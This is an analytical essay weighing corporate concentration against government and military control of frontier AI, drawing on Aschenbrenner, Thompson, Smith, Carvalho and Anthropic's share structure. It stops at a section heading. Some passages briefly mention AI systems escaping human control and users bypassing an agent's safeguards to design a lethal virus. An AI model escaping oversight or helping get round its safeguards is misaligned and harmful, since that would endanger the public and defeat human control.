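# Corporate concentration or military control: which poses the greater governance risk from AI

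## What corporate, government and military control of AI mean

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems write software, do research and find security holes in computer networks, and armies and intelligence agencies want them as much as businesses do. People who study the politics of AI disagree about where the greater danger lies. Some fear that private firms will gather power that voters never gave them and that no authority can check. Others fear that the state, especially the armed forces, will take control of these systems and use them with fewer restraints than a company faces. The dispute is mostly American because most of the leading companies are American and because the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has already clashed with one of them over who sets the rules.

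### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier company is one that develops them. In late 2026 the leading frontier companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Early in the year jhallard, who had done technical work at a frontier company for several years, listed the same three and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. Epoch AI, a research group that measures computing power, also counts Meta among the best-resourced developers. Meta hired researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but, by jhallard's account, still had not regained a place at the top.

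Other developers follow a few months behind. Some of them publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Whoever controls a frontier company therefore has a lead of a few months, and keeps it only while the company continues to improve its models.

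Few can afford to keep that lead. A frontier model needs many thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and even Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of theirs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the company's stock market listing documents, it had raised $141 billion and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

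Skilled staff are even scarcer. According to jhallard, no one knows a reliable way to build a frontier model, and what separates a leading company from a middling one is the knowledge of a handful of researchers. Success also makes further success easier, because better models attract more users, who provide data and revenue for the next model. A model that writes good code also helps its developers build its successor faster.

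Corporate control means that a company's executives and directors decide which models to train, whom to serve and which uses to forbid. Very few people can hold this power. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Their control is limited, though, because a developer that rents its computers depends on the companies that own them. Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI, and Google is also a direct competitor.

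### Seven degrees of state control

A government can take at least seven roles in dealing with these companies, ordered roughly from the one that leaves the company the most freedom to the one that leaves it the least.

As a customer, it buys access on terms the seller has set, and the seller can refuse. In June 2026 reports appeared that the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

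A regulator sets general rules that bind every company, and it doesn't have to buy anything to do so. President Biden regulated AI this way in 2023 through an executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes that order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. President Trump revoked it. Under his less demanding order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies may volunteer to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A separate clause states that this must not be read as a mandatory licence.

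A buyer can use a contract to decide how a product behaves and which uses the seller may forbid. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and then designated the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from government systems.

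The state can also become a part-owner. The Trump administration has taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM, and the president has announced talks on giving Americans equity in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants half of the equity, and neither plan has a clear legal mechanism. A month later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% government stake in the leading AI companies (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). How much control a stake brings depends on the votes attached to it. A single "golden share" with a veto over major decisions gives more control than a large holding without votes.

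A government can control AI without owning it by giving orders to the companies that develop it. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it switched both off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, though the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to public reporting, the alarm came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's two main suppliers of computing power. The government first let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*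 (2026). The US government has broader powers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry to serve national defence. Presidents have used it for steel in the Korean War and medical supplies in the Covid pandemic, and Biden's 2023 AI order also relied on it.

Nationalisation gives the government full ownership of a company or its assets. No American frontier AI company has been nationalised. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that, if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control.

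Under the fullest military control, the armed forces run the work themselves, choosing its aims and deciding who may see the results, as the US Army did in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a similar programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. A civilian agency could also run such a centralised project, in which one organisation trains the country's most advanced AI.

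The ranking is rough because a government with a 5% stake in a company may have less say over it than one that only regulates it. The June 2026 order restricted Anthropic more in one evening than a minority shareholder could in a year. A government can also combine these roles, as Washington did when it bought from Anthropic, opposed it and directed it within the same six months.

### Soft nationalisation

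Most of the ways a government can control an AI company leave it in private hands. Soft nationalisation is the growth of this control through contracts, rules and orders, without a transfer of ownership. A government worried about security can post permanent inspectors at a company, require security clearances for researchers, demand approval before a large training run, restrict who may be a customer, take seats on the board or allocate the chips. Each measure comes in mild and severe versions, and the government can combine them as events require while keeping an outright takeover in reserve.

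A government takeover, by contrast, would be hard to carry out. Google's AI work is closely integrated with the rest of a company worth trillions of dollars, and seizing any frontier company would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly. The Cairo Review therefore expects government control to increase in stages. The government would first gain visibility through reporting and testing, then a say over risky releases and who gets access. It would next become involved in operations through classified versions of models, dependence on defence contracts, and government priority in the supply of hardware and power. Formal nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures fell short or a crisis occurred. The same result can also come about without formal nationalisation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI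 Project* observes that if a government project monopolised the necessary computing power, private companies could no longer train frontier models, regardless of who owned their shares.

An invented scenario by jhallard offers a further reason for a government to hold back. The state demands access to a model, then a version without the refusals that the company trained into it, and finally control, and it gets each of these. Meanwhile, senior researchers leave, investors value the company less because of the political risk, and customers go elsewhere. The government ends up in charge of a company that is no longer at the frontier. The author is sympathetic to the laboratories, and no government has yet tested the scenario, but its mechanism is still believable because so much depends on a few mobile and wealthy people. The scenario is also an argument against heavy soft nationalisation,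 since the damage begins long before the government takes any shares.

The term is easy to overuse. Airlines and drug makers are heavily regulated, but they are not usually called nationalised, and contracts and reporting duties are an ordinary part of government. It seems better to reserve the term for cases where a company can no longer refuse an official's decision on a matter central to its business. The June directive met that standard while it was in force. The 30-day early access scheme does not, because it is formally voluntary, though several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access whatever the order's terms.

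A government can have extensive control over AI laboratories without owning them, as China's does. In what the Cairo Review calls "state steering", Beijing shapes nominally private laboratories through registration rules, procurement, planning and the supply of computing power, so it has less need to seize them.

### Civilian, military and personal control

"Government control" covers at least three arrangements. One is control by elected civilians, in which a legislature passes a law, civilian agencies apply it and courts can overrule the agencies. The companies say they want this. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint for a federal framework that decisions on frontier risks should be made by "representative government, not by private companies acting alone", with independent oversight. Anthropic objected to the June directive but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,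 provided it acts under a statute and on technical evidence.

Military control means that the armed forces or the defence department direct the development or use of AI. In the United States, a civilian secretary heads that department and the elected president is commander-in-chief, so the military legally answers to civilians. Military control still differs from other government control because officers work under classification and a chain of command, and their task is to defeat an adversary. Classification reduces the number of outsiders who learn of a decision, and the chain of command leaves fewer insiders free to refuse it.

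Under personal control, a head of state decides what each company may release, and to whom, without needing the legislature's agreement. Even mild executive orders tend toward this kind of control, because a president can issue or revoke them alone. For example, one president created the 2023 reporting requirement by executive order, and a later president revoked it.

Trump's June 2026 order combines corporate, government and military control. The president issued it without a new act of Congress. The departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War jointly design the early access scheme, but the director of the NSA decides which models it covers, after consulting civilian officials and on the basis of a classified testing process. The order gives no one a right to enforce it in court. Because the scheme is voluntary, this matters little for now. If it became compulsory, the same design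 would let a military intelligence agency decide in secret which products the government may hold back.

### Governance risk: three tests

Governance risk is the chance that those who control AI misuse it or make grave mistakes with it, and that nobody can find out, stop them or undo the result. It differs from the risk that terrorists misuse AI and the risk that AI systems escape human control, though a bad controller can make both worse. Power concentration, a related idea, is the gathering of economic, political or military power in few hands with weak checks on its use. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class it as a systemic risk, meaning it can arise from how AI fits into society without anyone intending it. The definition of governance risk gives three tests that apply equally to a chief executive, a general and a president.

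Companies have an advantage in keeping outsiders from finding out what they do with AI because they know more about it, and states have one because they can use legal secrecy. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough or a hidden weakness may catch governments unprepared. The public learned what little it did about the June directive that day because the company that received it published a statement.

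*Can anyone stop it?* This takes a person or body with both the authority and the means, such as a court, a legislature, a board of directors, a supplier, or employees who refuse to do the work. They must also act quickly, because frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, and a lawsuit can easily last longer.

*Can anyone undo the result?* A government can cancel a contract or, as in June, restore a service after 18 days. Nobody can recall model weights once strangers have downloaded them. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes from which humanity could recover from those it could not, and they include a stable totalitarian regime that no one can remove in the second group. Humanity cannot learn from mistakes of that kind, so it has to prevent them. An action can pass one of these tests and fail another. Publishing weights, for example, is completely open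 but irreversible.

### Who will control AI, and who should

Writers on this subject often mix predicting an outcome with recommending it. The Cairo Review says Washington is "not close to formal nationalization" and predicts that private ownership under tightening control is more likely. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a judgement about what should happen, which would be no weaker if government control were coming. The proposal from Schneier on Security is also a judgement, but it depends on a forecast because it applies only if the companies fail.

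*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which takes its models from nuclear arms control, relies almost entirely on judgement. It objects to corporate projects on grounds of legitimacy, because a private actor would make decisions affecting all of humanity with little guarantee of sharing the benefits. It objects to national projects because other states would fear them and might respond with force. It therefore argues for a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments, in which several decision-makers would watch over one another.

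In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) predict that today's light regulation cannot last, because governments will step in as AI gains military and economic weight. They judge that both light regulation and a US national project would be unacceptably dangerous, and they favour an international halt. By their own assessment, light regulation carries a high risk of misuse by malicious or careless actors and a medium risk of war and of locking in a bad regime, while a national project carries a low risk of misuse and a high risk of the other two. They rate the loss of human control over AI as a high risk under either arrangement.

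## The case that AI will pass to the national security state

Barnett and Scher expect governments to step in once AI becomes important enough to the military. Other writers go further and say the most capable systems will end up with the national security state, meaning the defence department, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. Some only predict this, while others also think it right, or at least better than leaving a private company with power that rivals a government's.

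### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than their human supervisors until spring 2024, when, by his account, the company fired him. That June he published the essay *Situational Awareness*. In chapter IV, "The Project", he makes the best-known prediction of a government takeover of AI, expecting "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and possibly as early as late 2026.

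The argument begins with Aschenbrenner's forecast of rapid AI progress. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and expected AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. Agents that could also do AI research would then build better successors, which would do the same. This would produce superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, by 2030.

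Aschenbrenner then argues that superintelligence would decide wars. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists getting through a century of military invention in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

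The rest of the argument depends on this step, which is also the hardest to check. The coalition won with equipment its soldiers already had and knew how to use, whereas a laboratory's lead is of little use in battle until somebody turns it into weapons. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow things down, but he answers that robots would do the manufacturing and that hacking alone might shut down an older kind of army.

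Even if he is right about the military stakes, the government could try regulating the companies instead of taking over AI development. One reason he gives for why regulation would fail is theft, which he considers sufficient by itself. China could compete by building data centres faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms, or by stealing the finished model. He argues that no private company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so the researchers would need vetting, constant monitoring and a secure building, and the data centres would need physical protection.

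His other reason is that a chief executive in command of superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, and would not even need the company's staff to cooperate, since AI would be doing most of their work. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for two centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is referring to the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back.

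Aschenbrenner expected Washington to respond to AI slowly at first, then suddenly after a shock. In early 2020 officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks Congress had voted to spend more than a tenth of national income. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for research, and a government committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months before the full effort began in December 1941. For AI, the shock might be a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI laboratories.

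He thought the result could be something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and need not be nationalisation in the legal sense. Laboratories, cloud companies and government would form a joint venture, which the laboratories would join more or less voluntarily. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and electricity.

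### How the forecast stands in December 2026

Most of the outcomes below come from *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that scores the essay against events up to May 2026. No government project has appeared since then.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Models that beat people with doctorates at solving problems by 2025 or 2026 | Largely came true. The top score on a graduate-level science test rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to 94% |
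| The leading laboratories merge into one national effort | No merger. They still compete |
| Congress votes trillions for chips and power | No. Companies and investors pay, as in Stargate, the $500 billion plan of OpenAI and its partners |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop AI | No. Washington strikes separate deals, and in 2025 it approved 70,000 advanced chips for two Gulf companies |
| Tighter limits on chips for China | The reverse. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China better chips, subject to a 25% charge |
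| Researchers move to a secure site | No, though commercial models now run on classified networks |

The technical forecasts did well, but the political ones did badly. This is a problem for the argument, which assumes that officials would take fright and act once they saw what the models could do. Officials have now seen a good deal, and in June 2026 they were alarmed enough to force two Anthropic models offline. But they relented within weeks, and no government project followed. Evidently, a government can be alarmed enough to intervene forcefully without starting a project of its own.

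Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that his forecast of a government project runs until the end of 2028, and he could add that it requires little. If a dense set of defence contracts counts as such a project, the forecast is well on its way to being met. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its model Claude became the first that the government cleared for classified networks. But nothing close to a single merged effort under government direction exists. Because the forecast could mean either, it is less bold than its dates suggest.

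The looser version, in which a government controls AGI without building it, seems more likely. *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, an online forum post, argues that a government can send armed officials to the company and tell its managers that it wants a say in every important decision. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) In June 2026, Washington used only a letter to exert control. One commenter objected that technology companies could fight back, since politicians depend on their platforms to reach voters and even to write to their own staff. Someone replied that this might protect Google and Meta, but that OpenAI and Anthropic don't control any media.

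*Against Aschenbrenner* raises a different objection, that the forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that the world failed to remove several threats to its existence in the twentieth century because appeals to protect the nation won out over appeals to protect humanity. If officials hear that national survival depends on winning a race, they are more likely to start one. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet the same chapter describes the government project as the only sane option, and he was plainly writing for people who could act on it.

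### Calls for a project, and warnings of one

Five months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress asked for much the same thing. On 19 November 2024, all twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Nothing shows that Aschenbrenner persuaded the commissioners, though the timing is consistent with the view that his forecast is self-fulfilling.

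The proposal's details are closer to defence procurement than to the wartime Manhattan Project. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defence would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of the queue at American suppliers. Private firms would still do the work. The recommendation leaves open who would command the result, the question that most worried Aschenbrenner. It also defines AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so the race it proposes is really towards superintelligence.

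The case for the recommendation was weak, and the Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare". Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. They also reported that Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who told them China was "racing towards AGI", advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that works for the military. Congress has not set up the programme. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the order uses the language of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to have the energy department's national laboratories use AI for science.

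By early 2026, executives were themselves talking about nationalisation. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports remarks by two of them from around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned that if the industry took away white-collar jobs and also failed the military, the result would be "the nationalization of our technology". Altman, answering questions from the public around the end of February, said he had long felt that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He didn't think this was very likely on the current path, and preferred a close partnership with the government.

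These remarks are poor evidence of what a government will do. Karp's company gains when other firms cooperate with the Pentagon, and Altman was thinking aloud just after OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. But they show that people with a lot to lose took the possibility seriously. In the same session, someone asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. She said no, because "We control which models we deploy".

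### Thompson's argument from power

Should a company have that control? The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued at the start of March 2026 that no government could allow it for long, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. The occasion was Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The argument has five premises:

1. Rules bind only where somebody has the power to enforce them. International law has no such enforcer, so in practice the strongest states decide what it means.
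2. A few capabilities are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. AI may become a capability of this kind. Thompson takes this from Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in January 2026 compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A private company that holds such a capability, and keeps the final say over its use, is building a power base that could rival the US military.
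5. No state will tolerate a rival of that sort. An elected government also has the better claim to decide, since the public can't vote out a chief executive.

Thompson concludes that either Anthropic will accept a subordinate position and let Congress and the president decide how its AI is used, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

The fifth premise combines a claim about democracy with a claim about how states behave, and Thompson relies mainly on the second. He credits the first to Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who had asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Thompson agrees with Luckey but calls his own argument "much more basic and brutal": the people with guns will not put up with an independent power. That would be equally true of a dictatorship, so the argument is a reason for Anthropic to expect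 this behaviour but doesn't show that the government would be right. Elsewhere Thompson does judge who should hold such power, writing that he would rather see the government wield it than Amodei, and that letting an unelected executive decide leads towards despotism.

Readers disagreed about what the essay was arguing. Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations, and reported that the journalist Nilay Patel had called it a "full-throated case for fascism". Both readings have support in the text, Patel's in the passages on force and Gruber's in those on elections.

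Thompson's third premise is conditional, and he acknowledges that today's models don't rival the US military. His argument therefore applies most strongly to people who, like Amodei, expect AI to become that powerful. It also depends on comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and there is reason to doubt that comparison, since a thief can endlessly copy a stolen model but not plutonium. Thompson's support for open models also weakens the comparison. He thinks the best defence against AI is more AI, and few people would say the same of nuclear weapons. If open models did make capable AI widely available, no single company would have the power base that the fourth premise describes.

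*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published in the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter, describes a hypothetical 1945 in which President Truman wants to buy two atomic bombs from a private company run by Robert Oppenheimer. The company will sell them only with a switch that disarms them over populated areas. It also keeps bombs of its own, on which it can turn the switch off. Few readers will side with the company, but the story depends on Truman having no other supplier. In 2026 the Pentagon had an alternative, and it reached its agreement with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic.

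### AI as a weapon in private hands

Noah Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei's, reached Thompson's conclusion with regret in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* Smith argues that a state must hold a monopoly on force, because if a private militia can beat its army, the state can no longer make laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. In his view, if one company alone controlled superintelligence, its chief executive would become "the Emperor of Earth", and if several companies did, their chief executives would become warlords. Smith expects any state, democratic or not, to try to seize frontier AI once it is about to become a weapon of mass destruction, and he sees no options besides submitting to the state or overthrowing it.

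The second half of the essay is about customers. AI agents can now carry out long tasks, so they could do harm themselves, whereas a chatbot could only give advice. Smith imagines an angry teenager who bypasses an agent's safeguards and has it design a lethal virus and find a laboratory to make it. Society tolerates cars, which can also kill, because the economy needs them, and it may decide to tolerate agents for the same reason. But Smith suspects the real reason for the lack of rules is that nobody has yet used an agent in a catastrophic attack, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001. Meanwhile, the public has these tools without licences, monitoring or central control.

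Smith combines two arguments that support different policies. Concern about customers supports licensing and monitoring, which a civilian regulator can do while companies keep making the product, as with guns. Only the worry about a company that could defeat the army supports state control of the developer itself. If licensing and inspection could keep a developer from becoming that strong, they would be the third option that Smith says doesn't exist.

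*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the state another role, as a deterrent power. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises its central idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the attempt with spies and cyberattacks, and perhaps by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each government has a reason to hold back. Deterrence falls to states because only they can credibly threaten this kind of sabotage, but they don't need to own a laboratory to do so.

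If deterrence works as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a crash programme to build an American lead in AI would provoke an attack. This counts against the plan in Situational Awareness, where Aschenbrenner dismisses an arms control treaty as fanciful and relies on a healthy American lead to give the country time to make its systems safe. Stratechery similarly warns that if China can't have advanced AI, it has a reason to destroy the Taiwanese factories that make everyone's chips. Aschenbrenner does foresee attacks on data centres, and treats them as one more reason to put the military in charge of protecting them. This seems too easy, because rivals can hardly overlook a project that needs the army to guard it.

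### Refusing a sale and commanding an army

The main reply to Thompson is that a supplier who refuses one use of its product doesn't command the army. The generals lose one option, but they can buy from another company, build their own system or do without, and they still decide whom to fight and how. Anthropic had ruled out two uses and said that, to its knowledge, neither exception had so far held up the military's adoption of its models. Thompson's phrase "controlling the U.S. military" greatly overstates the power this gave the company.

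Some people who accept much of the Pentagon's case still think it should have done no more than cancel Anthropic's contract. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Noahpinion quotes at length, thinks the military probably shouldn't agree to limits like Anthropic's and that companies probably shouldn't ask for them. But he argues that two administrations did agree, and that the sensible response to a bad contract is to cancel it. The guest interviewed in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* also thought the department was entitled to reject the terms, but objected to the punishment that followed. Thompson concedes some of this, allowing that replacing Anthropic with another supplier could be seen as the proper way to end the dispute.

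Thompson's side can answer that a company's refusal matters more when the government has no good substitute. If one company were far ahead with a technology that decided wars, its refusal would determine what the country could do. The leading companies are currently close together, so the Pentagon can replace any one of them with tolerable disruption. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could one day be decisive, the Pentagon could no longer rely on doing so. The power of a company's veto therefore depends much more on the size of its lead than on the wording of its contract.

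Luckey's more practical answer is that terms such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are vague, and somebody has to interpret them, possibly during an operation. A company that writes the conditions will want a say in what they mean. Stratechery cites a Semafor report that an Anthropic official discussed the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with a Palantir executive. The executive reportedly inferred that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected. Even so, a commander could reasonably worry about relying on a supplier who might have second thoughts. That worry justifies clear contracts, a second supplier, and dropping a company that won't accept clear terms, but it doesn't justify destroying the company.

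The best answer drops the point about vetoes and argues that the danger is a private company having the capability at all, whatever it lets the Pentagon do with it. Smith's emperor would be just as powerful after selling the army everything it asked for, and so would the chief executive whom Aschenbrenner imagines overthrowing the government. On that view, Thompson's first outcome, in which Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, solves very little, because Anthropic would still hold the models and the government would have only the company's promise. Meeting the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would also have left the models in Anthropic's hands. To remove the danger, the state would have to inspect and license the most powerful systems, or take them over. Thompson asks for new laws and stronger oversight, which only Congress can supply, and Gruber complained that Congress had been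 absent throughout.

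## The case that private concentration is the chief danger

People who regard private concentration as the chief danger often worry that a company could escape control long before it had any weapons, once businesses, voters and the government depended on it too much to refuse it anything important. This scenario is less dramatic than Smith's Emperor of Earth, who would have to be strong enough to defeat an army.

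The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fear of AI escaping human control has distracted people from the older question of who controls the controllers. In his worst case, which he calls a tail risk because it is unlikely but bad enough to plan for, a few firms end up supplying much of the world's mental labour to every other industry. This could happen because AI, unlike earlier machines, automates thinking, and one system can do many kinds of it. A company can also sell it worldwide over the internet, so distance doesn't protect local rivals. The outcome depends on the best AI continuing to need enormous sums of money and know-how that the leading firms keep to themselves.

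### The price of entry

In January 2025, Carvalho's example of a huge expense was xAI's Colossus supercomputer, whose chips had cost three to four billion dollars. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). The company can make commitments this large because investors will fund them. It went public in November and expected to net about $117 billion from selling shares (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

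No university can afford to train a frontier model, and neither can a small firm without a large company's backing. Both can still do useful work on others' models, but they can look inside a frontier model only if its developer publishes the weights, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't do for their best models. The cost of training therefore also limits who can check what the companies say about their own products.

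Carvalho thinks a few AI companies could come to dominate the economy, which nobody expects of the few firms that build airliners. The reason is what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose an accounting firm dismisses most of its staff and rebuilds its work around one company's AI. The supplier can then raise its price until it has taken most of what the firm saved, because going back to human staff would cost the firm even more. Accounting, customer support, marketing and consulting would be exposed first, and capable robots would extend the problem to manual work.

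The weak point is that a supplier can charge only for the advantage its model has over the next best one. If a slightly worse model costs much less, the accounting firm will switch. Carvalho avoids this problem by assuming that the leading companies act together, which would be easier if the government limited their number and exempted them from some antitrust rules. So his argument depends on either a cartel or a large gap between the leaders and everyone else.

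### Chips, data centres and models in the same hands

Although many AI products are on sale, a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts their share at the start of 2024 at 63%. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed. The other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia's chips.

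Google designs chips, rents out data centres and trains frontier models. Zinner reports that it also bought about $10 billion of shares when Anthropic, its tenant and competitor, went public. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered it a loan to help pay for that equipment, bought about $1 billion. Such a supplier gains when Anthropic does well, but it can also hurt Anthropic badly by withdrawing.

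Carvalho expects companies like these to keep buying what they depend on, including land, power stations and chipmakers, as well as the firms that turn their models into products. Government backing would let them borrow more cheaply than other buyers. He calls the result an "AI black hole" that draws in a large part of the world economy. He gives two more modest examples, Amazon's purchase of a nuclear-powered data centre for $650 million and Microsoft's agreement to buy electricity from a company that hopes to have fusion power by 2028. Firms that need a lot of electricity have always made deals of this kind, so these two are weak evidence that the AI industry will absorb others.

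The ownership figures also overstate how much computing power any one developer controls. Epoch AI points out that Google's chips serve its cloud customers and the rest of its business as well as its AI laboratory. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A new competitor could in principle rent some of the rest, but it would mostly have to rent from the same five owners, several of which have their own models to protect.

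### Who votes at Anthropic

Power can also be concentrated inside a company. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 gives an unusually clear view of how one frontier company arranges this. Lichtenberg (2026) explains it for Fortune in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The company has five classes of share, and these four show where control lies:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
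|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

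Anthropic warned investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The exception is when a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the vote, which is then divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and can do so without losing any voting power, because that comes from the separate Class F share. The founders lose control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

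The trust is the main check on them. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. Four of the five seats are filled by Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who belongs to a group that advises the government on national security. The public elects none of them. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

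Founder control is common in technology. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. It also has a respectable purpose, since it prevents investors from forcing the founders to put profit ahead of caution. But if the founders made a grave mistake, only a handful of trustees and the directors those trustees had chosen would have the authority to stop them. OpenAI's board used similar authority to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but had to agree to reinstate him within a week.

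### Models that stay inside the company

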